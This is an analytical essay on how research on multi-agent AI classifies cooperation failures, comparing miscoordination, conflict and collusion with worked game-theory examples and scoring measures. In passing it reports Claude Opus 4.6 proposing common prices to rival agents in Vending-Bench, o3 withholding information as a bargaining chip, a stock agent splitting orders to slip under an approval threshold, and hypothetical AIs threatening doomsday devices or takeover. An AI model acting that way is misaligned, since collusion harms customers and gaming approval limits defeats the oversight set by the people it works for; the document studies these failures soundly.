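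Private information can also cause the crash. Suppose one driver in five has a sturdy car and would lose only 2 in a crash, and drivers cannot tell which cars are sturdy. If drivers of sturdy cars drive on and the others swerve, each driver faces an 80% chance that the other will swerve. Driving on is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in a sturdy car and −1.2 in an ordinary one, while swerving is worth −0.2 in either. No driver would gain by switching, and 4% of the time both drivers have sturdy cars and crash. Saying "my car is sturdy" would not help, because every driver would like the other to believe it.

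### Incompatible commitments

Clifton's main example of catastrophic miscoordination is two agents that each commit to accepting only certain settlements and to punishing the other side otherwise. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both AIs may lock in their demands before discovering that the demands are incompatible.

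Suppose each AI can demand either 60% or 40% of the resource. If both demand 40%, they split it evenly, and if both demand 60%, they fight, which is worth −50 to each. If each percentage point of the resource is worth 1, the payoffs are those of Chicken multiplied by 10, with 50 added. Demanding 60% is therefore the better choice for an AI if the other is more than 90% likely to demand 40%. If both AIs believe this about each other, both will demand 60% and they will fight.

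The ability to commit would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it helps cause the fight. An AI that had not locked in its demand could back down after seeing the other's demand. Clifton warns that making AI systems better at commitment could increase this risk while reducing others. Classifying conflicts by cause is useful partly because the wrong diagnosis could lead developers to make the problem worse.

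Conditional commitments offer only a partial solution. Each AI could commit to demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But as DiGiovanni notes, the other AI could exploit this by demanding more, so each may prefer to make its demand unconditional. Better disclosure does not fully solve the problem either, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others will commit to.

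The Center is therefore also studying ways to make such failures less harmful. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands a 50% share of a successor system's values, while another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to take over without using the device. They would still have miscoordinated and ended up in conflict, but the conflict would be less destructive for both.

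The Center on Long-Term Risk's vocabulary has shifted somewhat since 2022. On its research page, the abstract of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) still uses "miscoordination" for failures in games such as Chicken. The Center's 2026 agenda instead refers to "cooperation failures", the broad term from Clifton's 2020 agenda, and to incompatible demands.

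DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) sets aside private information and commitments that others cannot trust, which make up much of Fearon's explanation of war. Most of the remaining failures would count as miscoordination in the 2022 post's terms. The model also does not assume that agents maximise expected utility or reach an equilibrium, so Clifton's argument for a complete list of causes does not apply to it.

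### The evidence needed to identify a cause

To apply the cause criterion, an observer needs to know what each agent believed about the others, what private information it had and could have disclosed, and which commitments it could have made. A record of the agents' actions does not provide this information.

Suppose the record shows only that the two scheduling agents each repeated their own proposal until Thursday. Each may have expected the other to give in, which would be miscoordination. Each may instead have been testing how much the other's principal cared about the restaurant, which would make private information the cause. Or both may have been so unforgiving that they preferred no lunch to giving way, in which case there is no inefficiency to explain. Clifton notes that such agents behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although they never chose to make any.

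An experimenter can narrow down the cause by offering the agents a new option. In Chicken, this could be a binding agreement to toss a coin for who swerves. The agreement is worth 0 to each driver on average. Drivers who randomise expect −0.1 without it, so they would sign. Drivers who are 95% sure that the other will swerve expect 0.45 from driving on, so they would refuse. Drivers of sturdy cars would also refuse, because they expect 0.4 without the agreement.

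To tell the last two groups apart, the experimenter would have to ask the drivers how likely the other is to swerve and compare their answers with how often drivers actually swerve. The drivers of sturdy cars would correctly say 80%, while the overconfident drivers would overestimate it at 95%. This comparison requires a record of many encounters, because a single crash is compatible with either estimate.

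## The Cooperative AI Foundation's taxonomy, which combines two criteria

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the survey that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, classifies failures by both what the agents want (the preference criterion) and how the interaction ends (the outcome criterion). This does not require observers to identify the cause of a failure, which they often lack the evidence to do.

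The survey covers causes separately, as seven "risk factors". Two of them, private information and difficulty in making credible commitments, are also among Fearon's three explanations of war. One factor can lead to different failures. Private information, for example, can cause miscoordination between agents with the same goal or conflict between agents with competing goals. Several factors can also contribute to one failure, as when private information starts a conflict, the agents' reactions to each other escalate it, and a lack of trust prevents a truce.

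Clifton's 2022 post treats miscoordination as a cause of conflict. The survey treats the two as separate kinds of failure, although Clifton co-led its section on conflict.

### What people want and what the agents want

The survey classifies failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives align. The objectives can be exactly the same (common-interest games), different but overlapping (mixed-motive games), or completely opposed (constant-sum games).

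| | Same objectives | Overlapping objectives | Opposed objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want the agents to cooperate | Miscoordination | Conflict | Left out |
| People do not want the agents to cooperate | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion among some of the agents |

The survey does not divide collusion by the agents' objectives. In the usual cases, such as price-fixing, these objectives overlap, but agents with the same goal can also collude if that goal is bad for people. The last cell is an inference. Two agents with opposed objectives gain nothing by colluding, but in a larger group, some can gain at the expense of the rest.

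If the taxonomy ignored what people want, ordinary competition would count as conflict. Suppose two petrol stations earn 10 each if both charge high prices and 6 each if both charge low prices. If only one charges a low price, it earns 12 and the other earns 3. Competition leads both to charge low prices. For the stations, this is an inefficient outcome of a mixed-motive game, because both would earn more at high prices. But their customers benefit, so the taxonomy does not treat it as a failure. If the stations keep prices high instead, that is collusion. The survey describes a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition.

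A more recent example appears in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026), a paper on copyright markets run by AI agents. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents during the Vending-Bench evaluation and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". The agents' cooperation met their own objectives but failed by the standards of competition law.

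### The definitions of miscoordination and conflict

According to *Multi-Agent Risks*, agents miscoordinate when, "despite a mutual and clear objective", they cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. This definition requires a shared objective and a result that falls short of the best one. The survey defines conflict as any inefficient outcome of a mixed-motive interaction, so conflict also requires an inefficient outcome, but among agents whose objectives differ.

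Combining the criteria distinguishes failures that look the same when judged by results alone. Under the survey's definitions, a payoff of 0 for each player is miscoordination in Pure Coordination but conflict in Bach or Stravinsky, because the players disagree about which outcome is best only in the second game.

Miscoordination is also a matter of degree. If the best result is worth 10 to every agent, a team that gets 2 has miscoordinated more than a team that gets 7. Conflict has no equally simple scale, because the Pareto frontier usually contains several outcomes. The players who went to different concerts lost 3 and 2 compared with meeting at the Bach concert, but 2 and 3 compared with meeting at the Stravinsky concert.

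The definition of conflict covers the exhaustion of a shared resource as well as wars and lawsuits, so the survey discusses GovSim, the benchmark on shared fishing, in its section on conflict. If each model wants a larger catch for itself, a collapse of the fish stock counts as conflict whether the models were greedy or misjudged how much they could take. This makes the label easier to apply but less useful for choosing a remedy.

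Some of the survey's other examples fit its definition less clearly. In an experiment by Rivera and colleagues, language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even when they had peaceful alternatives. This counts as conflict under the survey's definition only if some nation could have done better without making another worse off. The survey also lists coercion and extortion, although a successful threat can produce an efficient outcome.

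### Why the survey calls all of this conflict

The survey uses "conflict" for any cooperation failure in a mixed-motive setting, and acknowledges in a footnote that people often use the word more narrowly. It avoids the label "cooperation failure" for these cases because that would also cover miscoordination.

An earlier version of the taxonomy had no single label for failures in mixed-motive games. Lewis Hammond, the survey's lead author, presented it in a December 2023 talk, also called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. He asked "what sort of game are the agents playing?" and called the failure in a common-interest game miscoordination. For mixed-motive games, he listed "cooperation failures, conflicts, tragedies of the commons".

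A one-word label is more convenient but can mislead. Suppose one scheduling agent accepts the other's choice of restaurant, but its message never arrives and the lunch does not take place. This is conflict under the survey's definition because the two people still prefer different restaurants, even though neither agent worked against the other. A reader who sees only the label would probably imagine something more hostile.

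### A crash that fits both definitions

The boundary between the two failures is less clear than in the table, because *Multi-Agent Risks* also uses the term miscoordination when the agents' objectives are only approximately the same. Its example is the two self-driving cars that could each gain a little by overtaking but would both lose far more in a collision.

The survey gives no payoffs for this example, but those of the game Chicken fit it well. A car that pushes ahead while the other holds back gains 1 at the other's expense, and each car loses 10 if they crash. The crash is conflict, because the game is mixed-motive and both cars would have done better in any other outcome. It is also miscoordination, because avoiding a crash affects both cars' payoffs much more than getting ahead does.

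On Axelrod's measure of conflict of interest, Chicken scores about 0.03 with these payoffs, compared with 0.11 for Bach or Stravinsky. If a low score means that the players' objectives are approximately the same, the crash in Chicken is a better candidate for miscoordination than two people going to different concerts in Bach or Stravinsky.

Suppose instead that overtaking is dangerous even when the other car holds back, with a 20% chance of a crash that gives both cars a payoff of −10. The expected payoff is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 for the overtaker and 0.8 × (−1) − 0.2 × 10 = −2.8 for the other car. Both cars do best when both hold back, and neither can gain by overtaking, whatever the other does. Their objectives still differ slightly, since each would rather overtake than be overtaken, but neither has any reason to act on the difference, so a car that overtakes anyway has made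 a mistake.

One way to clarify the boundary, which the survey does not propose, would be to ask whether the difference in objectives ever gives an agent a reason to put the shared goal at risk. The crash would then be conflict in the version with Chicken's payoffs, because a car gains by pushing ahead if it expects the other to hold back. It would be miscoordination in the version where overtaking is dangerous in itself, because neither car has such a reason.

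Requiring identical objectives for miscoordination would also remove the overlap, but few failures between agents with different principals would then count as miscoordination. According to the survey, virtually all real-world strategic interactions of interest have mixed motives. Two cars that crashed because neither saw the other would be classed as in conflict if each had even a slight preference for arriving first.

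### Incompatible strategies on both sides of the boundary

The survey's discussion of both failures also includes this mechanism. One of its examples of miscoordination is "incompatible strategies", where each agent's choice is sensible but the choices don't work together, as when one driver keeps left and another keeps right.

This problem does not arise in two-player games of pure conflict. In Matching Pennies, a player who chooses heads or tails at random, each half the time, breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore prepare an agent for such a game without knowing who it will face. In Pure Coordination, by contrast, an agent's success always depends on its partner.

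Mixed-motive games can also have many incompatible solutions, and the survey's section on conflict lists this as a possible cause. There may be several reasonable ways to divide a resource, but the parties may fight if their demands add up to more than there is. Clifton's 2022 post calls this miscoordination. The survey also uses the word this way in its section on private information, where it describes methods for avoiding "miscoordination in mixed-motive settings". By the survey's own definitions, however, a failure in such a setting would be conflict unless the agents' objectives were nearly the same.

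The survey has more than 40 authors, and different people led the sections on miscoordination, conflict and private information, which may explain the inconsistency.

### Are they only working categories?

A defender of the taxonomy could reply that it is meant to organise research, not to put every case in exactly one category, so an overlap does little harm. For miscoordination, the survey recommends work on communication, conventions and predicting other agents. For conflict, its suggestions include incentives, trust and principles for choosing between solutions. Self-driving cars could benefit from both kinds of work, since they need a convention about who gives way and a reason not to exploit cars that follow it.

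This is a reasonable defence, but the survey does not make it. The survey describes its risk factors as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, but does not say this about miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It presents these three as answers to questions about objectives, which suggests that each case has one answer. The overlap would also make incidents hard to count consistently, because two people could apply the definitions correctly to the same crash and record it differently.

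According to the survey, miscoordination should become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but conflict and collusion may get worse because more capable agents can pursue their own objectives more effectively. Both predictions apply to a crash that fits the definitions of both miscoordination and conflict.

An announcement is enough to coordinate agents that have the same preferences, but in the benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, letting models exchange messages made crashes in Chicken more common. This is some evidence that Chicken behaves like a conflict in this respect, even though the players have a strong common interest in avoiding a crash.

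The survey also discusses failures that come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, rather than from competent pursuit of their objectives, separately with the risk factors. This boundary is hard to maintain for miscoordination, because if better abilities would remove most of it, a lack of ability must cause much of it. The failures of the CooperBench coding agents that forgot their promises could therefore count as either miscoordination or incompetence.

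### An experiment with two driving conventions

The survey's clearest case of miscoordination is an experiment in which two cars have to let an emergency vehicle through. The researchers fine-tuned (trained further on specialised examples) two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One learned US driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. GPT-4 generated the training examples, and people checked them.

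In each simulation, an emergency vehicle approached the two cars from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision, a model that can interpret images, described the scene in words to both driving models. Each model then chose an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". The researchers counted a failure whenever the cars' moves conflicted and blocked the emergency vehicle.

The two fine-tuned models failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), often because they chose different sides. Two ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%). Either convention would have cleared the road if both cars had followed it, so the models could fail without disagreeing about whether to let the vehicle through.

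The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the different conventions, because the ordinary models were not fine-tuned, and fine-tuning itself might have made the other models worse drivers. A pair fine-tuned on the same US rules would have been a better control. But the frequent disagreement about sides suggests that the conventions explain most of the difference.

The researchers describe the experiment as simple and warn that it may not reflect driving with complex sensors and continuous control. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The cars also could not agree on a side beforehand. A newer model might do better by responding to the other car's movement, but it would face the same problem if both cars had to choose at the same time.

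Even here, the label depends on what counts as a model's objective. If each model's objective is to clear the road and the models merely disagree about which side is correct, the failure is miscoordination. If training has given each model a preference for its own side, the situation resembles Bach or Stravinsky, and the failure is conflict under the strict definition. The survey assumes a shared objective, which is reasonable because the only purpose of both conventions is to let the vehicle pass.

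### How later texts changed the terms

The Cooperative AI Foundation had already changed the definitions when it announced the survey on its website. The announcement, *New Report* (2025), describes miscoordination as "failure to cooperate despite shared goals" and conflict as "failure to cooperate due to differing goals". The words "due to" add the cause criterion to the definition of conflict, because the differing goals must now be the reason for the failure.

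In the example of the lost message about lunch, the two people preferred different restaurants, so the failure was conflict under the survey's definition. Under the announcement's definitions, it was not conflict, because the lost message caused it rather than their preferences, and it was not miscoordination, because their goals differed. Hammond also signed the announcement, so the change probably came from shortening the definition rather than from a deliberate revision.

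Other texts extend miscoordination to agents with separate goals. Jurcys and Fenwick first repeat the survey's division by objectives, but then apply "miscoordination" to cases where "individually rational AI agents produce a collectively suboptimal result". This usage implies the outcome criterion, plus the condition that each agent acts rationally. They also mention the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of how miscoordination occurs, but mutual defection in that game is conflict under the survey's definition.

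One of their examples is an agent that sells licences to a creator's work. When a dozen other agents ask for licences at once, the selling agent assumes that demand is high and raises the price, and all of them refuse. Suppose each licence is worth 6 to a buyer and costs the creator nothing, and the agent asks for 10. At a price of 4, the creator would have earned 48 and each buyer would have gained 2. Everyone missed a gain, but the survey would classify the failure as conflict because the creator wants a high price and the buyers want a low one.

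In another of Jurcys and Fenwick's examples, a seller's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, while a buyer's agent walks away after two. This is also conflict under the survey's definition, but it is closer to miscoordination in Clifton's sense, since each agent follows a fixed rule that would work with a different partner. Jurcys and Fenwick say the agents may share a broad goal, such as completing as many licensing deals as possible, which would bring the examples closer to the survey's definition of miscoordination. But they also describe the creators' agents as trying to maximise short-term revenue for their principals.

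The Gradient Institute, an Australian organisation, uses "miscoordination" similarly in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for organisations that run several AI agents. The report cites the survey in a section on mixed motives, then describes miscoordination as cases where agents "converge on locally stable but globally suboptimal behaviours". This again implies the outcome criterion, but it also requires the bad result to be stable. In Clifton's fault tree, miscoordination cannot occur in equilibrium, so a stable result of this kind would need a different label. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, fits the Gradient Institute's description but not Clifton's.

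Their main example of mixed motives is a company with two agents, one that tries to keep products in stock and one that tries to avoid tying up cash in unsold inventory. When the cash agent delays orders, the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and excess stock. Reid and colleagues say both agents still achieve their own targets. If so, the outcome might be efficient in terms of the agents' objectives and bad only for the company, although the shortages and excess stock suggest that the agents also did worse than they could have.

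*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) has no separate category for conflict in its list of multi-agent risks. It describes coordination failures in which agents "work at cross-purposes", producing unintended outcomes "through miscoordination rather than collusion". This description is closest to the outcome criterion, because working at cross-purposes could mean that the agents want different things or that they have misunderstood each other.

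A year after its first report, the Gradient Institute used "miscoordination" differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to "failures of coordination between cooperating agents", such as misunderstood messages and faulty handoffs of work. The word "cooperating" suggests that this definition uses the preference criterion, and the emphasis on misunderstandings adds the cause criterion.

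The chapter that introduces these failures is about agents that a single organisation governs. In its example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without saying where the contractor is. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would have prevented this by prompting the booking agent to ask for the missing information.

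The definition does not require common governance, however. The same framework applies the term to agents from different organisations that interpret a word such as "deadline" differently. It puts failures that arise from divergent interests into a separate category, "strategic and incentive failures". One of its examples in that category is a team of agents within one organisation that use up a shared daily allowance for an online service, so agents with the same owner do not necessarily have the same objectives.

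Some researchers use the term "inter-agent misalignment" instead. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, report that it is one of three main categories in MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. They treat it as a problem of coordination and communication, although the term may suggest a difference in goals because "alignment" in AI safety usually concerns what a system is trying to do. They trace such problems to roles that developers describe in ordinary language and to communication rules that nobody has formally verified, which implies that they use the cause criterion.

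These differences make statistics about miscoordination hard to interpret. The 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues cites a study in which "inter-agent miscoordination" accounted for roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems. This category included failing to ask for clarification and withholding information. An agent may withhold information because it does not realise that a partner needs it. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, however, OpenAI's o3 withheld information that it described as a bargaining chip. The survey's definitions would separate these cases if o3's bargaining reflected a different objective from its partner's, but the statistic counts both kinds of withholding together.

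## Scoring alignment and capability separately

Agents can miss a better result because their preferences clash, because they are bad at cooperating, or both. Sourbut and colleagues therefore score alignment and capability separately, each from 0 to 1, instead of choosing a label. Low alignment corresponds roughly to conflict and low capability to miscoordination, although their paper uses neither term.

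"Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games" models an interaction in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. The agents' game gives the agents' payoffs for each outcome, and the principals' game gives the principals' payoffs for the same outcomes. The paper defines four measures. Two concern a principal's control over its agent. Individual alignment is how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's, and individual capability is how well the agent pursues its own preferences. The other two, collective alignment and collective capabilities, concern cooperation between the agents.

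In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a fast motorway and a slow coast road. A car gets 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the coast road. If both cars take the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. The passengers' payoffs differ from the cars', partly because the first passenger likes the coast.

| Car 1 / car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
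|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast / fast | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Fast / slow | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Slow / fast | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Slow / slow | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

A car always does better on the fast road, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other car also takes it and 6 instead of 0 if not. In the only Nash equilibrium, both cars take the fast road and average 3. The maximal welfare, the highest average the cars can reach, is 4, which they get by splitting up. The ideal welfare, the average if both cars could have their favourite outcome at once, is 6, but only one car can have the fast road to itself. The gap between 6 and 4 comes from the cars' conflicting preferences, and the gap between 4 and 3 comes from their failure to cooperate.

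### Collective alignment

To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues first put all payoffs on a common scale. From agent *i*'s payoffs *u*ᵢ they subtract a central value *c*ᵢ, and they divide the result by its overall size *s*ᵢ:

*v*ᵢ = (*u*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ

Any two payoff tables that represent the same preferences, including preferences over gambles, give the same *v*ᵢ. The group's payoffs are *g* = Σ(*u*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / *S*, where *S* is the sum of the agents' sizes. They rank outcomes in the same order as average welfare. Collective alignment (CA) depends on how far the agents are from the group:

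CA = 1 − Σ (*s*ᵢ / *S*) × *d*(*g*, *v*ᵢ)

Here *d* is the distance between two sets of payoffs, measured the same way as size. The score is 1 only if all agents have identical preferences, and 0 in a zero-sum game.

For each car, Sourbut and colleagues use the midpoint of its payoffs as the centre and the largest distance from that midpoint as the size. Both equal 3 for each car. In the order of the table, the first car's scaled payoffs are 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, the second car's are 0, −1/3, 1 and −1, and the group's are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. The largest difference between each car's scaled payoffs and the group's is 2/3, so collective alignment is 1/3.

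They use this version only to simplify the arithmetic, since it can score preferences as completely opposed when they are not. Their experiments use the mean payoff as the centre and the square root of the sum of squares as the size. The table applies both versions to the small games used earlier. The cars' first score and two welfare figures come from the paper, and the other numbers follow from the definitions.

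| Game | CA, largest gap | CA, squares | Maximal welfare | Ideal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0 | 1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0.67 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.33 | 0.37 | 3 | 3 |
| Two cars | 0.33 | 0.35 | 4 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0.05 | −1 | 0 |

Like Axelrod's measure of conflict of interest, these scores put Chicken closer to a common interest than Bach or Stravinsky. The Stag Hunt scores much lower, even though both hunters prefer the same outcome, because the scores take every outcome into account, including those in which one hunter deserts the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores almost the same as a zero-sum game, which seems too low for a game in which both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

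### Collective capabilities

An agent's individual capability is the share of the available gain it captures, given what the others do. It is 1 if the agent makes its best response and 0 if it makes its worst. For the two cars, this is the probability of taking the fast road.

The collective score starts from the result that the agents would reach without cooperating. Let *M* be the maximal welfare and *E* the average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. Let *F* be the worst average compatible with the agents' individual capabilities, which equals *E* if they always make their best responses. The agents have collective capabilities of CC if they achieve an average of at least

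*F* + CC × (*M* − *E*).

For the cars, *M* is 4 and *E* is 3. The table gives the scores that follow for each result.

| Result | Average | Individual capabilities | *F* | Collective capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 3 | 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One fast, one slow | 4 | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Both slow | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the highest collective scores that each result allows, because the score describes what agents achieve reliably, and a pair that splits up once may just have been lucky.

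In the split, the car on the slow road scores 0 for individual capability because it got 2 when it could have got 3. A considerate car therefore looks incompetent to anyone who sees it only when it cooperates, so Sourbut and colleagues want to observe agents acting alone as well as together.

They also want the measures to be independent, so that a good score on one cannot hide a problem with another. They prove that whatever values any three of the measures take, the fourth can still take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. For the sake of this independence, alignment covers all outcomes and not just equilibria, because the agents' abilities determine which equilibria they can reach. For the same reason, the ability to cooperate is not part of the game. If two agents can coordinate by watching a shared signal, a modeller could add the signal to the agents' possible actions, but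 this would create a new game with a different alignment score. The authors remark that defecting is the only thing to do in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, and that agents with better cooperative abilities would not have been in one.

### Do lotteries count?

No single outcome is better for both cars than 3, 3, because when they take different roads, one gets only 2. Sourbut and colleagues therefore call 3, 3 Pareto-optimal in an appendix. But if the cars toss a fair coin to decide who takes the slow road, each expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4. Even without a shared coin, each expects 3.2 if both independently take the fast road 80% of the time. So 3, 3 is Pareto-optimal only if randomising is ruled out. The paper's main definitions allow agents to randomise, so the appendix's label is inconsistent with those definitions.

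When lotteries count, efficiency depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If having the fast road alone were worth 3.5 instead of 6, the coin flip would give each car 2.75 on average, and 3, 3 would be efficient with or without lotteries. In the five small games introduced at the start, counting lotteries doesn't change which outcomes are efficient.

One reason to count lotteries is that a coin toss is easy to arrange, but nothing forces the loser to accept the result. The car that loses the toss gets 2 if it accepts and 3 if it takes the fast road anyway, whereas in Bach or Stravinsky neither player gains by ignoring the coin. The lottery is therefore available to the cars only if they can commit to it, or if they meet often enough to punish cheating. Someone who excludes the lottery would find no failure in 3, 3, while someone who counts it would call 3, 3 a conflict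 under the Cooperative AI Foundation's definition. The cause, from Clifton's list, would be inability to commit.

This question doesn't arise with average welfare, because no lottery can have a higher average than its best outcome. The maximum is therefore 4 with or without a coin.

### What the principals lose

Sourbut and colleagues prove that collective alignment (CA) limits the gap between ideal and maximal welfare. With *n* agents, this gap is at most *K* × (*S*/*n*) × (1 − CA), where *K* is a constant that depends on how size is measured. For the cars, *K* is 1 and *S* is 6, so the limit is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the gap between the ideal welfare of 6 and the maximal welfare of 4.

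The main theorem limits the principals' welfare regret, their shortfall from the best possible average:

regret ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*E* − *F*) + (1 − CC)(*M* − *E*)] + *R*

Agent *i*'s individual alignment, IAᵢ, is 1 minus half the distance between its scaled payoffs and its principal's. The size of that principal's payoffs is *p*ᵢ, and *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. The remainder *R* covers cases where the agents' payoffs give some principals more weight than others.

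The first car's alignment with its passenger is 1/3 and the second's is 5/6. If both cars take the fast road, and *r* is taken as 2/3, the upper limit on the passengers' regret is about 3.67. Of this, 2.33 comes from the cars' misalignment with their passengers, 0.67 from the cars' failure to cooperate and 0.67 from the remainder. The actual regret is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

The cars may cooperate well by their own standards but do little for the passengers. Suppose the cars' individual capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 and their collective capabilities are 0.5, so the cars average at least 3.5. If they average exactly 3.5, the passengers average between 3.75 and 4.56 when the second car gets most of the use of the fast road, but only between 2.75 and 2.83 when the first car does.

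Close alignment between the agents doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number, say from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The best reply to 100 is 99, the best reply to 99 is 98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, in which both name 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, yet they get 2 each when they could have had 100 each. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to prove that collective alignment can approach 1 while the principals lose nearly everything, even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and always plays a best response.

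Small mistakes can be just as harmful. For any level of individual error, however slight, there is a game in which perfectly rational agents would reach the ideal welfare but agents with that much error could end up close to the worst possible result.

### Experiments with random games

To test how the measures affect principals, the researchers generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, kept the others at 0.9, and ran 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which the researchers attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser. Because the payoffs were random, the experiments are weak evidence about which measure matters most in real interactions.

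A second set of experiments tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes. Alignment is fairly easy to estimate, because the observer can apply the formulas to the outcomes in the sample. Capabilities are harder to estimate because they determine which outcomes the agents produce, so the observer may never see the better or worse outcomes needed for comparison. Sourbut and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative and that the observer sees the agents both alone and together. Under these assumptions, and with enough data, the lowest average payoff the agents get together, divided by the highest, is an upper limit on their collective capabilities.

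In tests on 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes, alignment was far easier to infer than capabilities. The upper limit on the capability score can be far above the true score. Suppose the two cars cannot cooperate, and they sometimes both take the fast road and sometimes split up by luck. Their lowest average payoff is 3 and their highest is 4, so the limit is 3/4, or 0.75, although the true score is 0. Adding 100 to every payoff does not change the cars' preferences, but it raises the limit to 103/104, or about 0.99.

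These estimates also assume that the observer can see the payoffs of every sampled outcome. For AI agents, much of the problem is working out those payoffs, because the agents' objectives are hard to identify.

### Problems with the scores

Collective alignment depends on the units of the agents' payoffs. Multiplying the second car's payoffs by 10 leaves both cars' preferences unchanged, but raises the score from 0.33 to 0.78 because the second car now dominates the group's average. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately give larger payoffs more weight so that stronger preferences count for more. This is reasonable for people if we can compare the strength of their preferences, but the authors accept that AI agents' payoffs may have no common unit.

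They reply that cooperation can be understood as finding gains for everyone, without comparing payoffs. Efficient results also maximise some weighted sum of the agents' payoffs, so the trade-offs that agents make imply a set of weights. But the point about weights holds only if lotteries over outcomes are allowed. Without lotteries, (3, 3) is efficient, yet one of the two splits has a higher weighted sum whatever weights the cars receive.

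The capability score has a different problem. It measures agents against an equilibrium they may never reach. In Pure Coordination, two players who each toss a coin are in the worst equilibrium, with an average payoff of 0.5 and a collective capabilities score of 0. If one player always chooses A and the other always chooses B, like drivers with opposite conventions, their average payoff is 0, below the worst equilibrium. The formula then treats each player as individually incompetent. If separate tests show that both respond well to a partner whose choice they know, no score between 0 and 1 fits the pair. The same happens with Clifton's overconfident drivers in Chicken, so the measure handles some of the clearest cases of miscoordination badly.

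A possible solution, given in a footnote to the paper, is to replace equilibria with rationalisable outcomes. In these, each agent responds sensibly to something the others might sensibly do, even if it guesses wrong. The worst such outcome in Pure Coordination is a mismatch, so the players with opposite conventions would score 0 for collective capabilities but could still count as individually competent.

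### Later work on the same distinction

Later researchers have mostly kept the distinction between alignment and capability but measured it in other ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, whose lead author also co-wrote the delegation games paper, cites that paper for the point that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. But the survey sorts failures into categories rather than scoring them.

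*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, points out that when a model fails to cooperate in a mixed-motive game, the reason is unclear. It argues that any failure in a purely cooperative game must come from a lack of coordination ability. Using such a game amounts to setting collective alignment to 1 by design, which works only if the agents adopt the shared goal.

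The experiment on free information-sharing by Yadav and colleagues, including Sourbut, suggests that some models do not cooperate even when they can. It did not use the 2024 measures, but they are easy to apply. If an agent's payoff is its own revenue, refusing to share is an equilibrium in which almost no tasks get finished. A model's collective capabilities score is therefore roughly its output divided by the simple program's, which is 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.17 for o3. o3's low score probably reflects unwillingness more than inability, but the measure cannot separate the two because Sourbut and colleagues designed it to ignore how agents manage to cooperate.

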